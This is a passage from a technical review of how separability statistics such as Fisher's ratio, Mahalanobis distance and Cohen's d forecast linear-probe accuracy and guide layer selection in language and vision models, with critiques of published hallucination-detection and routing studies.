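| 6 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The line is within about 0.02 of the formula up to $s$ = 3. Beyond that it overshoots, because AUROC can't exceed 1.

A straight line fitted to AUROC against MCS had an $R^2$ of 0.935 to 0.994 across the eight combinations. With ordinary cosine similarity, $R^2$ was lower for every combination and fell to 0.06 on the general language tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* attributes this to the activations having 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimension below 100, so that ordinary cosine similarity gives weight to thousands of directions along which the data barely vary. Correlations between coordinates also matter. When Ying and colleagues kept only the variances of the individual coordinates in $T$, $R^2$ on the general language tasks fell from 0.936 to 0.002.

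These $R^2$ values come from fitted lines, so they don't show that the predicted numbers are right. The fitted slopes are better evidence. They were close to 0.564, and most were slightly below it, as expected from the flattening near the top.

### When AUROC stops being linear in MCS

Ying and colleagues show four ways the straight line can fail. Using the pooled within-class covariance instead of $T$ lowered $R^2$ from 0.98 to 0.83. The formula then gives exactly $s/\Delta$, which doesn't flatten as $s$ grows, so AUROC plotted against it follows a curve. Its scale also depends on each task's $\Delta$.

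With a difference-of-means probe as the reference, $R^2$ was 0.79. The derivation requires $S_W w^*$ to equal $\delta$, which holds only for Fisher's direction, so with any other reference the MCS depends on more than $s$ and $\Delta$. Logistic regression was close enough to Fisher's direction in these experiments that swapping one for the other changed $R^2$ by less than 0.05.

When $\Delta$ is small, the slope differs between tasks. The slope at the centre is 0.25 for $\Delta$ = 1, 0.40 for $\Delta$ = 2, and 0.47 for $\Delta$ = 3. On simulated tasks with $\Delta$ between 0.1 and 2, the points for each task formed a tight line, but a single line fitted to the points from all tasks had an $R^2$ of only 0.67.

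Class imbalance also changes the slope, because the factor of ¼ in $T$ becomes $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of positive examples. With 10% positives and a large $\Delta$, the slope at the centre rises from 0.56 to 0.94. Mixing simulated datasets with 50%, 10%, 2% and 0.4% positives gave an $R^2$ of 0.84.

All four problems come from using MCS as a substitute for $s$. A forecast computed directly from the SNR needs no reference probe and doesn't depend on $\Delta$ or the class balance.

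### Fisher distances above 20

The common slope requires a large $\Delta$ on every target task. Ying and colleagues call $\Delta$ the Fisher distance and report values from 22 to 2,725. If the true distance were 22, the best linear probe would have an AUROC within $10^{-50}$ of 1. They state that probes trained and tested on the same task all had an AUROC above 0.95, but an AUROC of 0.95 requires an SNR of only 2.3, and 0.999 requires 4.4.

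Most of this difference comes from how the paper estimates the distances. It computes each distance on the training half of the target data, which has at most about 2,000 examples, while Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 coordinates per activation, so the sample covariance has no inverse. For Fisher's direction, the paper adds $10^{-6}$ to every variance, and it presumably does the same for the distance. With so few examples, the classes' sample means almost always differ along some directions in which the within-class sample variance is exactly zero. Dividing by $10^{-6}$ in those directions makes the distance enormous.

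Two identical classes would produce similar values. If each had 1,000 examples in 8,192 dimensions, with isotropic noise of standard deviation 0.1 per coordinate, the estimated distance would be about 350, although the true distance is zero.

The reported averages also rise with depth in Llama-3.3-70B, from 123 at layer 20 to 285 at layer 33, 534 at layer 50 and 852 at layer 65. Unlike a true Mahalanobis distance, this estimate depends on the scale of the activations. With a fixed constant of $10^{-6}$, doubling every activation roughly doubles the distance. Since activations in transformers tend to grow with depth, scale is a likely reason for the trend. Someone who used these distances to choose a layer might just pick the one with the largest activations.

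The relation between MCS and AUROC holds despite the inflation. The closed form follows from algebra alone, so it also holds when the means and covariances come from a sample. If the reference probe separates its own training half almost perfectly, its scores there are nearly the same as the labels. The MCS is then nearly the correlation between the old probe's scores and the labels. That correlation depends only on $s$, which is not inflated because the old probe came from other data.

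The common slope may therefore depend partly on having little data. With enough target examples, the reference probe would stop fitting noise and the estimated $\Delta$ would fall towards its true value. A task with a true $\Delta$ of 3.3, which allows an AUROC of 0.99, would have a central slope of 0.48 instead of 0.56.

### A formula for learning from a few examples

An earlier numerical forecast comes from neuroscience. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) sought to explain how a brain or a network can learn a new visual category from one to five pictures. Their classifier averages the activations of $m$ training examples per class and assigns a new example to the class with the nearer average.

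Let the classes $a$ and $b$ have covariances $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$. Sampling error in the two averages affects both the direction of the classifier and its threshold. In the notation used here, the main terms of their formula are

$$\text{SNR}_a=\frac{\frac12\left(|\delta|^2+\frac{1}{m}(\text{tr}\,\Sigma_b-\text{tr}\,\Sigma_a)\right)}{\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma_a\delta+\frac1m\left(\delta^\top\Sigma_b\delta+\text{tr}(\Sigma_a^2)\right)}},$$

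and the predicted error on examples of class $a$ is $\Phi(-\text{SNR}_a)$. This SNR measures half the gap between the means, so with unlimited data and equal covariances it is half the SNR along $\delta$.

The second term in the numerator is a bias towards the class with the smaller spread. It arises because the average of a few widely scattered examples tends to lie far from everything, including new examples of their own class. When the network had to tell prairie gentians from plumbago after one training picture of each, it classified 87% of the prairie gentians correctly but only 44% of the plumbago. $J$ has the same value whichever class is tested, so it can't explain this difference.

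The term $\delta^\top\Sigma_a\delta$ in the denominator measures how much new examples vary along the line between the means. Sorscher and colleagues call this signal–noise overlap, and it's the only noise term that more training data doesn't reduce.

The full formula also has a term for noise directions that the two classes share. If both classes have covariance $S_W$, this term is as large as $\text{tr}(\Sigma_a^2)/m$ and can't be ignored. Let $q$ be the share of the within-class variance that lies along $\delta$, and let $r=\text{tr}(S_W)^2/\text{tr}(S_W^2)$ be the effective number of noise directions, as before. Then, leaving out terms of order $1/m^2$,

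$$\text{SNR}\approx\frac{J}{\sqrt{2qJ\left(1+\frac1m\right)+\frac{2}{mr}}}.$$

The formula therefore combines the same scatter ratio $J$ with the number of examples, the effective dimension and the overlap. If $J$ = 0.3 and the noise is spread evenly over 10 directions, the predicted accuracy is 81% with five examples per class and 89% with unlimited data. If the same total noise is spread over 35 directions, the predictions rise to 95% and 99%.

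Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They took 1,000 new categories with 500 pictures each and compared predicted and measured error for pairs of categories. With five training pictures per category, average accuracy was 98.6%. The measured errors lie close to the theoretical curve, which has no fitted parameters. They also found a good match between predicted and measured error in recordings from 168 sites in macaque inferotemporal cortex, an area that represents objects. Average accuracy with five training pictures per category was 84% for these recordings.

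The test falls short on one requirement because it appears to use the same pool of pictures to estimate the means and covariances and to train and test the classifiers. This should matter little for the network, where the upward offset in $J$ is only 0.002 with 500 pictures per category. The offset is 0.02 for the macaque data, which had 50 pictures per object.

The extra terms mattered for comparing layers, because $J$ alone would not have predicted the fall in few-shot error across the early layers of trained networks. In those layers, the distance between category means relative to the spread stayed roughly constant, and error fell because the effective dimension rose and signal and noise overlapped less.

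The forecast applies to nearest-mean classifiers with few examples. On the same features, a maximum-margin linear classifier performed about as well as a nearest-mean classifier with up to about eight examples per class, and better with more. The formula will usually underestimate the accuracy of a logistic probe trained on hundreds of examples, because the probe can learn to cancel noise that can't be identified from the class means.

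### Tests since 2025

St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, tested the few-shot formula on brain scans of people looking at photographs. They grouped the images into 12 broad categories, such as food, vehicles and sport, and used 580 activity patterns per category. Measured five-shot errors followed the theoretical curve closely across pairs of categories. The formula also worked on the output of a network trained to imitate the brain responses. These results independently support the formula, using noisier data and much broader categories than the original experiments.

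*Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) uses the same theory to study how well networks generalise to relational rules absent from training.

Another line of work predicts an average over many tasks. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* considers tasks that depend on the same hidden variables and derives the average error after $p$ training examples:

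$$E=\frac1\pi\tan^{-1}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2pc^2r}+\frac1f+\frac1s-1}.$$

Here $c$ measures how strongly individual neurons correlate with the hidden variables, and $r$ is the effective dimension of the neural responses. The factor $f$ is larger when different variables use separate directions, and $s$ (which no longer denotes an SNR) is larger when less of the noise lies along those directions. Only the first term shrinks with more data. The derivation assumes that $p$ is large, but according to the 2024 preprint of the same work, the prediction holds even for small $p$. An average over tasks can help compare representations, but it can't forecast a probe's accuracy on one particular label.

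The two-class formula doesn't extend easily to hundreds of classes. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, tried to predict each class's accuracy in 36 vision, audio and language models. Their classifier takes the dot product of an activation with every class mean, scaled to unit length, and picks the class with the largest result.

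Consider an example of class $k$, and divide all scores by the length of that class's mean. Let $R$ be the within-class spread relative to that length. The score for the correct class is then $1+R\sigma_k z$, where $\sigma_k$ is the fraction of the spread (as a standard deviation) that lies along the class's own mean and $z$ is standard normal. The score for a rival $j$ averages $g_j$, the cosine between the two means, and varies with standard deviation $R\sigma_j$. Its variation has correlation $\rho_j$ with $z$. If the rivals' scores are independent once $z$ is known, the accuracy is

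$$E_z\prod_j\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\sigma_k-\rho_j\sigma_j)\,z+(1-g_j)/R}{\sigma_j\sqrt{1-\rho_j^2}}\right).$$

Avidan and colleagues include only the 20 rivals along whose means the class varies most, because others rarely win.

The formula alone overestimated accuracy in every model. The paper attributes this to heavy tails. An error occurs when the highest of many rival scores beats the correct one, and extreme scores are more common than a Gaussian predicts. The paper therefore multiplies $R$ by one constant per model, fitted to the measured accuracies. The constant was 1.12 for Qwen3-32B, where the task was to predict which of 320 common words came next in a children's story, and 1.32 for the image model DINOv3 7B. After this adjustment, the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was about 0.95 in both models, with typical errors of about 7 and 4 percentage points, respectively.

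The test fits one constant for hundreds of classes, which leaves little room for overfitting. The constant also correlated at 0.90 with a direct measure of tail weight across the 36 models. Setting the constant from the tails, without using any measured accuracies, would make the test much stronger.

One of their experiments shows why a trace ratio can't predict accuracy. They randomly rotated each class's DINOv3 activations around the class mean, which preserves the total spread and the distances between means. The trace ratio therefore stayed the same, but average accuracy rose from 85.5% to essentially 100%. The original errors came from noise along the class means, and the rotation moved nearly all of that noise into other directions. Total spread also predicted accuracy poorly across models. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, the average $R$ increased from 1.98 to 2.20, while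 accuracy rose from 41% to 57%.

Kishida's *A geometric theory of few-shot learning* reports that in simulations of the two-class theory with many training examples, the measured error kept falling below the prediction. Kishida calls this a finite-dimension correction, but the cause seems to be a missing factor of $1/D$ in the overlap term. The simulation draws points from a unit sphere in $D$ dimensions, so each coordinate has variance $1/D$. Writing the formula with covariance matrices, as above, avoids the problem.

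### Fixed and fitted directions

The successful SNR forecast and the implausible Fisher distances come from the same experiments and the same half of the target data. The SNR forecast uses the old probe's direction, which was fixed before Ying and colleagues looked at the target data, whereas the Fisher distance uses the direction that best separates those particular examples.

With a fixed direction, the width of the layer doesn't matter. If the direction is useless and there are 250 examples per class, the measured SNR has a standard deviation of about 0.09 around zero, and the forecast AUROC will usually be between 0.47 and 0.53. Fitting Fisher's direction to the same 500 examples in 100 dimensions would instead give a forecast AUROC of about 0.76.

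Choosing the best of several fixed directions inflates the forecast slightly again. Among 100 useless directions with independent scores, the best would have an SNR of about 0.22 on these examples, giving a forecast of 0.56. This inflation is far smaller than that from fitting a direction, but it could still change the order of layers whose true values are close.

A direction can even be fixed without any examples of the new classes. Sorscher and colleagues learned a map from word vectors to the average activations of the 1,000 categories that the network already knew. They then used the names of new categories to predict where the class means should be. If $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the predicted means and $\mu_a$ is the true mean of class $a$, the relevant SNR is

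$$\frac{\frac12\left(|\mu_a-y_b|^2-|\mu_a-y_a|^2\right)}{\sqrt{(y_a-y_b)^\top\Sigma_a(y_a-y_b)}}.$$

The formula contains no term for the number of training examples, because the direction doesn't depend on any. It again matched the measured errors closely. Classification from names alone was 93.4% accurate on average, slightly better than the 92.0% from one training picture per category. The predicted means were less accurate than a single picture's activation, but the direction between them contained less noise.

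Someone choosing a layer usually has no fixed direction. The closest equivalent is the held-out SNR, which requires training a classifier at every layer. None of the tests above compares a forecast based on $\Delta$ from a layer's activations with the accuracy of a logistic probe trained on the same layer.

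## Ranking the layers of one model

To choose a layer for a probe, a measure only has to rank a good layer first, not predict accuracy well at every layer. $J$ can sometimes do this even though it leaves out much of what determines accuracy. In the largest test of layer selection, $J$ found a nearly optimal layer every time, although a random layer from the same half of the network would usually have been almost as good.

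### Rank correlation and selection regret

Spearman correlation measures how well two orderings agree. Suppose there are $n$ layers and no ties, and let $e_\ell$ be layer $\ell$'s rank by the separability measure minus its rank by probe performance. The correlation is

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_\ell e_\ell^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. A high correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice of layer, as in this example with six layers (rank 6 is best).

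| Probe AUROC | Rank by AUROC | Rank by measure A | Rank by measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.65 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Measure A has a Spearman correlation of 0.94 but a selection regret of 0.15, because it ranks the top two layers in the wrong order. Measure B has a correlation of −0.14 but a regret of zero. B is therefore better for finding one good probe, while A is better for studying how a property develops through the network.

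A measure's regret is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the average regret of a layer picked at random. In this example that baseline is 0.21, so measure A avoids only 28% of the loss from random choice. If the baseline were 0.005, even a measure with no regret would be of little use.

Sampling noise can make regret look larger than it is. If 16 layers have the same true AUROC and each measured value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.005, the highest measured value will exceed the true value by about 0.009 on average. A randomly chosen layer will then seem to have a regret of about 0.009 on average, although its true regret is zero. Probes at different layers usually share test examples, which makes their errors similar and reduces this effect. The cleanest solution is to pick the best layer on one set of examples and compute the regret on another.

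Ties affect the correlation too. If several layers have an AUROC of 1.000, each gets the average of the ranks they occupy. A separability measure will normally still assign them different values, and the correlation can then no longer reach 1. With $m$ tied layers out of $n$, its maximum is

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{m^3-m}{n^3-n}}.$$

If 10 of 32 layers tie in probe accuracy, the highest possible Spearman correlation with an untied measure is 0.98, and it falls to 0.87 if 20 tie. Near-ties are worse, because accuracy differences of 0.001 between excellent layers are mostly noise but can change the ranking as much as large differences do. A larger test set separates some of these layers. Otherwise, regret is the better statistic, because choosing one perfect layer over another loses no accuracy.

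### Shared trends with depth

Because neighbouring layers have similar activations, they also have similar values of almost any measure. A correlation over 32 layers therefore rests on far fewer than 32 independent observations. If the correlation between one layer and the next is $a$ for the separability measure and $b$ for AUROC, and this dependence fades geometrically with distance, the effective number of layers is roughly

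$$n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}.$$

With $a=b=0.8$, 32 layers count as about 7 independent layers. A correlation of 0.35 would be statistically significant for 32 independent layers, but with 7 it would have to be about 0.75. With $a=b=0.9$, the 32 layers count as only about 3, and only a nearly perfect correlation within a single model would be convincing. Finding the same relationship in other models and with other labels is much stronger evidence than a small p-value computed across layers.

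A trend with depth can also produce a high correlation between otherwise unrelated quantities. Suppose AUROC at six successive layers is 0.61, 0.64, 0.71, 0.74, 0.81 and 0.84, and a measure is 8, 22, 28, 42, 48 and 62 at the same layers. Both rise at every step, so their Spearman correlation is 1, but the layer number would rank these layers equally well. The measure rises most where AUROC rises least, and after subtracting a straight line in depth from each series, the correlation between the residuals is −1.

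The conceptor study probably has a problem of this kind. A conceptor is a filter that keeps each principal component of the activations to a degree that depends on its variance. If $r_j$ is the variance of component $j$, the filter multiplies that component by

$$g_j=\frac{r_j}{r_j+\lambda}.$$

*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* measures separability with the "quota", the average of $g_j$ over all dimensions. It computes the quota on its own sentences about sentiment, politics and depression, then correlates it across layers with the AUROC of logistic probes on six public benchmarks. The correlation is positive in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and in 20 of them it is higher than the correlation for a simpler statistic, the share of variance in the first ten components.

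The quota uses neither the texts nor the labels of the benchmark, so it can't measure how well a layer separates the benchmark's classes. Probe performance and the quota may correlate only because both rise with depth. The study uses the same $\lambda$ at every layer, so multiplying all activations by a constant above 1 raises every $g_j$ and therefore the quota. Activations in transformers tend to grow with depth, which would raise the quota even if the layers' geometry were otherwise identical. The 30 positive results also aren't independent, because benchmarks tested in the same model share much of the same depth trend.

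Subtracting a smooth trend from both series before correlating them is a useful check, but it removes part of what a layer selector needs. Probe performance often rises towards the middle of a network and then falls. Subtracting a flexible trend would remove that whole curve and leave only small differences between neighbouring layers. A measure could then have a detrended correlation near zero and still peak in the right region. Because the detrended correlation only tests whether the measure tracks those small differences, regret is needed to test whether it finds the peak.

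A more direct test uses two labels whose probes peak at different depths in the same model. Both labels are tested on the same layers, so a useful measure must peak at a different layer when the label changes. Published comparisons don't always allow this test. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the best layer for detecting hallucinations across all three datasets was between 12 and 14 for Llama-3.1-8B, between 14 and 16 for Mistral-7B, and always 18 for Qwen2.5-7B. Reusing the best layer from one dataset would have worked well on the others, with no need to compute a measure.

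### Choosing layers for a router

The strongest evidence for $J$ comes from Varshney and colleagues at NVIDIA, whose router chooses a language model for each question by predicting which ones will answer it correctly. The router runs the question through an open model called the encoder and reads the activation at the last token, before any model has written an answer. The encoder can be different from the model whose success the router predicts, so the method also works for models whose activations are not public.

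The study used six encoders from the Qwen3.5, gpt-oss and Nemotron families. It tested each with three pools of target models: 11 large, 20 small, and 9 of mixed size. The pools had between 9,662 and 14,469 questions per model, with 85% used for training. The two classes were questions a target answered correctly and questions it got wrong.

For each of the 18 combinations of encoder and pool, Varshney and colleagues projected the activations onto 100 principal components, computed $J$ at every layer in the upper half of the encoder, and picked the layer with the highest value. They also trained a penalised logistic probe at each of these layers and found the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC for each target. The losses below are the AUROC from this exhaustive search minus the AUROC from each selection method.

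| How to pick the layer | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Highest $J$ | 0.0004 | 0.0011 |
| Lowest anisotropy | 0.0035 | 0.0095 |
| Highest effective dimension | 0.0058 | 0.0326 |
| Random layer from the upper half | 0.0076 | 0.0205 |
| Last layer | 0.0077 | 0.0174 |

Anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations, and effective dimension is the number of directions that contribute substantially to the total variance. Neither uses the labels. The values for a random layer are averages over all the layers in the upper half, so a single randomly chosen layer could lose more than 0.0205.

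$J$ was the best practical method, or tied for best, in 16 of the 18 combinations, and was within 0.0003 of the best in the other two. On average, it removed about 95% of the loss from picking a layer at random.

But the choice of layer made little difference. With about 8,200 training questions, an AUROC of 0.80 for one target has a standard error of about 0.005, so an average loss of 0.0076 is not much larger than the uncertainty in a single measurement. For Nemotron Super, choosing a layer at random lowered AUROC by at most 0.0055 in any pool, so skipping the selection step would have had little effect.

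The results for Qwen3.5-122B are more convincing. Choosing a random layer lost between 0.017 and 0.021, while choosing by $J$ lost at most 0.0002. Choosing the last layer lost between 0.004 and 0.007, so some layers in the upper half must have been considerably worse than the last. Choosing by $J$ avoided them, but in the mixed pool, choosing the layer with the highest effective dimension lost 0.033, more than a random choice.

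The study leaves out the lower half of each network, where probe performance may vary more. It doesn't report a rank correlation, so $J$ might have ordered the remaining layers badly while still being highest at the best one. The comparison may also overstate how well $J$ predicts probe performance, since Varshney and colleagues appear to have computed $J$ and the cross-validated AUROC on the same training questions. Random features of those questions could raise both at the same layer, though this effect should be small with thousands of questions and only 100 components.

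### Why inverting the covariance was unnecessary

$J$ ranks layers correctly if its relation to $\Delta$ is about the same at each one. In the notation for uncorrelated axes, where $\delta_j$ is the gap between the class means along axis $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the within-class variance, the ratio between the two measures is

$$c=\frac{\Delta^2}{J}=2\,\text{tr}(S_W)\sum_j\frac{\delta_j^2}{|\delta|^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\lambda_j}.$$

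The sum is an average of $1/\lambda_j$ weighted toward axes along which the classes differ more. For isotropic noise in $k$ dimensions, $c=2k$. If $c$ is constant across layers, $J$ and $\Delta$ give identical rankings, even if $c$ is unknown and the noise is far from isotropic.

The value of $c$ doesn't have to be exactly constant across layers. Under the Gaussian formula, AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.80 correspond to values of $\Delta^2$ that differ by about 9%, so $J$ would put two such layers in the wrong order only if $c$ were at least 9% larger at the better one. Even then, choosing the worse layer would lower the AUROC by only 0.01, and a larger loss would require a larger change in $c$.

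In the NVIDIA study, $c$ probably stayed fairly stable for several reasons. All layers of an encoder processed the same questions, and residual connections made neighbouring layers similar. Keeping 100 components at every layer excluded directions with very small variance. Such directions can make $\Delta$ large while hardly affecting $J$. The study also rescaled features using the training data, which would have limited the effect of "rogue" dimensions if it was done before PCA.

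Sampling error was also small. With 8,200 questions in two equal classes, it raises $J$ by 0.0002 at every layer, while an AUROC of 0.79 in 100 dimensions of isotropic noise corresponds to a $J$ of 0.0065. A constant offset of any size would leave the ranking unchanged.

The AUROCs in the study ranged from about 0.74 to 0.87, well below the region where large differences in $\Delta$ barely affect performance. The layers could therefore have a meaningful order.

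Varshney and colleagues didn't compare $J$ with $\Delta$, so their results show only that layer selection could succeed without an inverse covariance, not that $J$ was better. With so many questions and only 100 components, the plug-in distance would also have been accurate. A true AUROC of 0.79 would have produced a forecast just below 0.80.

### Ranking layers by Cohen's d

Lee and colleagues were much less favourable about a related measure, Cohen's $d$, which is the SNR along a chosen direction. They wrote that ranking layers by it "fails systematically". They selected the five layers with the highest $d$, trained a ridge logistic probe at each, and averaged the five predictions. They compared this with choosing the five layers whose probes had the highest cross-validated AUROC in the training data. The table gives averages over three language models.

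| Layers used | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five by cross-validation | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Top five by $d$ | 0.926 | 0.950 | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| All layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Middle layer only | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Random layer only | 0.879 | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.918 |

The layers chosen by $d$ did worse than those chosen by cross-validation on every dataset, by 0.005 to 0.016. On HaluEval-Dialogue, five probes selected by $d$ did worse than one probe at the middle layer. Overall, averaging all the layers, which requires no ranking, did slightly better than selecting by $d$. These results support the claim that $d$ was a poor selector in this setting, but the average loss was 0.011, so "fails" is a strong word for it.

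The comparison with a random layer doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing layers by $d$, because the $d$ method also averages five probes, and averaging usually helps by itself. When the layers were chosen by cross-validation, the average of five probes beat the best single layer by up to 0.009. An average of probes from five random layers would have been the right baseline for $d$, but the paper doesn't report one.

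Lee and colleagues explain the result by saying that $d$ selects scattered layers instead of the continuous band "where the mean-shift is most pronounced". This explanation is incomplete. If the gap between the class means, relative to the noise, were largest in that band, $d$ would select it. The best layers probably have another advantage that $d$ does not measure, such as noise that a trained probe can cancel.

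The evidence for this is indirect. Under the Gaussian AUROC formula, the squared SNR of the ridge probe was 2.4 to 4.1 times that of the mean-difference direction, depending on the model and dataset, so the gain from combining other directions is large and varies considerably. If it varies as much between layers, choosing layers by $d$ will often give the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues report these values only at the best layer, so the variation between layers is unknown.

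Sampling bias may also have affected the ranking. If they computed $d$ on the same examples that determined the direction, even identical classes would have a squared $d$ of about

$$r\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right),$$

where $r$ is the effective number of noise directions. With the size of TruthfulQA, this gives a $d$ of about 0.3 when $r$ is 100 and almost 1 when $r$ is 1,000. Unlike the offset in $J$, this one changes from layer to layer and favours layers with widely spread noise. The paper doesn't explain how it computed $d$ at each layer. But $d$ also lost 0.012 on HaluEval-Dialogue, which has almost five times as many examples, so sampling bias is unlikely to be the main cause.

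The good result for $J$ and the poor one for $d$ don't directly contradict each other, because the tests differed in several ways.

| | Varshney and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | $J$ on 100 components | Cohen's $d$ |
| Layers compared | Upper half | All layers |
| Probe | One logistic probe on the same 100 components | Average of five ridge probes on all dimensions |
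| Average loss from a random layer | 0.008 | 0.034 |

The choice of layer mattered about four times as much in the hallucination experiments as in the routing study. On TruthfulQA, choosing a layer at random lost 0.061, three times the largest average loss in the routing study. The hallucination probes could also use low-variance directions, which PCA had removed in the routing study. Both differences make selection harder. The published numbers don't separate their effects, but computing $J$ and $d$ on the same layers, with and without PCA, would.

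There was also little reason to avoid training the probes, since using $d$ instead gave a worse result and saved at most about 30 seconds. Lee and colleagues report that scoring all layers by cross-validation took about that long on one GPU for 5,000 examples.

### Selecting several layers together

The five layers with the highest separability may be a poor set even if each is good by itself, because neighbouring layers contain much the same information. Yao, Feng and Xia encountered this problem in *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) when they built a hallucination detector from several layers.

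Their method starts with the activations at the last token of the question, $h_Q$, and at the last token of the answer, $h_A$. It removes the part of the answer activation that points along the question activation:

$$v=h_A-\frac{h_A\cdot h_Q}{|h_Q|^2}\,h_Q.$$

The aim is to remove variation that depends on the question's subject. One version of the detector scores each layer by the $J$ of $v$ between correct and hallucinated answers. The other averages this score with the $J$ of the question activation.

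To avoid choosing neighbouring layers, Yao and colleagues add layers one at a time and reduce the score of any layer that resembles one already in the set. For a set $\mathcal S$ of chosen layers, the score of layer $\ell$ becomes

$$J_\ell\left(1-\lambda\max_{s\in\mathcal S}\left|\cos(\bar v_\ell,\bar v_s)\right|\right),$$

where $\bar v_\ell$ is the average of $v$ at layer $\ell$ and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, a layer with a $J$ of 0.10 and a cosine similarity of 0.95 to a chosen layer would score 0.005. A layer with a $J$ of only 0.04 but a similarity of 0.5 would score 0.02 and go in first.

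The detector then keeps the coordinates with the highest one-dimensional Fisher ratios in each chosen layer, joins them into one vector, and trains a small neural network on it. The comparison of selection methods used Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, on the question-answering dataset TriviaQA.

| Selection method | AUROC, 5 layers | AUROC, 10 layers | AUROC, 15 layers | The 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
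| Highest $J$ | 84.9% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 19, 20, 21, 22, 23 |
| Last layers | 84.3% | 85.1% | 86.6% | 35, 36, 37, 38, 39 |
| Random | 86.5% | 86.7% | 86.9% | varied |
| Even spacing | 86.8% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0, 10, 20, 29, 39 |
| $J$ with the penalty | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 10, 19, 26, 33, 39 |

Ranking by $J$ alone chose five neighbouring layers and did worse than five random layers. The penalty raised AUROC by 2.4 points, mostly by spreading the layers out, since even spacing was 1.9 points better than $J$ alone. Adding $J$ to the spacing gained another 0.3 to 0.4 points, about as much as random selections vary. This is weak evidence that $J$ contributed anything, especially as it comes from one model and one dataset.

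The experiment shows that ranking layers separately isn't enough to choose a good combination. It doesn't show that $J$ led to a poor choice of single layer, since layer 19, 20 or 21 may well have been the best for one probe.

The form of the penalty is also questionable because it compares the average activations of two layers, not their information about the label. The similarity of these averages doesn't determine whether probes at the two layers make the same mistakes. Comparing the probes' errors would measure redundancy more directly, but would require training the probes.

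Lee and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. Their best sets were five neighbouring layers, and a method that favoured diverse layers lowered the average AUROC from 0.954 to 0.944. The results may differ because the two studies combine layers differently. Lee and colleagues weight every probe equally, so a weak layer lowers the average. Yao and colleagues use a network that can give a weak layer little weight and still use any new information it contains.

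Joining features doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues trained one ridge probe on the joined full activations from three widely spaced layers, and its AUROC was only 0.870. Yao and colleagues discarded many coordinates first, which probably made their larger input easier to learn from.

### Plateaus and the separation law

In some networks, separability and probe performance level off together. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* measured a "separation ratio" at every layer of models compressed to four bits per weight. This ratio is the distance between the class means divided by the spread within the classes. In Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, it increased through the early layers and was roughly level in the second half. Probe performance followed a similar curve, with a maximum AUROC of about 0.91 near layer 14 of 32.

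This agreement helps rule out early layers but doesn't help much in choosing among later ones. Any two quantities that rise and then level off will look alike on a plot. The study capped each dataset at 400 examples and tested on 20% of them, so an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. Small differences between layers on the plateau are therefore unreliable.

Separability can also keep improving after accuracy has stopped. Hangfeng He and Weijie Su described a striking case in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* (2023), which studied image classifiers. They measured the spread within classes relative to the distance between them as

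$$F=\text{tr}(S_W S_B^+),$$

where $S_B^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $S_B$, which inverts it only along the directions that the class means span. Smaller values mean better separation. In trained networks, each layer multiplied $F$ by roughly the same factor $\rho<1$, so that

$$F_\ell\approx\rho^\ell F_0.$$

On a logarithmic scale, $F$ falls along a straight line from the first layer to the last.

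For two classes of equal size, $S_B=\delta\delta^\top/4$, and a short calculation gives

$$F=\frac{4\,\delta^\top S_W\delta}{|\delta|^4}=\frac{4}{\text{SNR}^2},$$

with the SNR taken along the mean difference. The law therefore implies that the SNR of a mean-difference probe grows geometrically with depth. Suppose each layer halves $F$ and the SNR starts at 1. With Gaussian classes, the probe's accuracy would be as follows.

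| Layer | $F$ | SNR along $\delta$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 98% |
| 6 | 0.06 | 8 | 99.997% |
| 8 | 0.016 | 16 | 100% to 12 decimal places |

From layer 6 to layer 8, $F$ falls by the same proportion as from layer 0 to layer 2, but accuracy rises by 0.003 points instead of 15. Picking the layer with the smallest $F$ is harmless here because probes on all the late layers are nearly perfect, but the size of the drop in $F$ does not indicate how much the probe improves.

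He and Su, like Alain and Bengio, trained their networks to output the classes that the measure compares, so their law is a poor reason to expect the last layer of a language model to be best for a probe. The quantised Llama model's separation ratio levelled off in the middle of the network, contrary to what the law would predict.

### Labels that coincide with something else

Even if a measure ranks layers perfectly by probe performance, the layer it selects may best represent something other than the intended property. For example, with the labels in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, a Fisher ratio would select the layer where task format is clearest, and that choice could still have zero regret.

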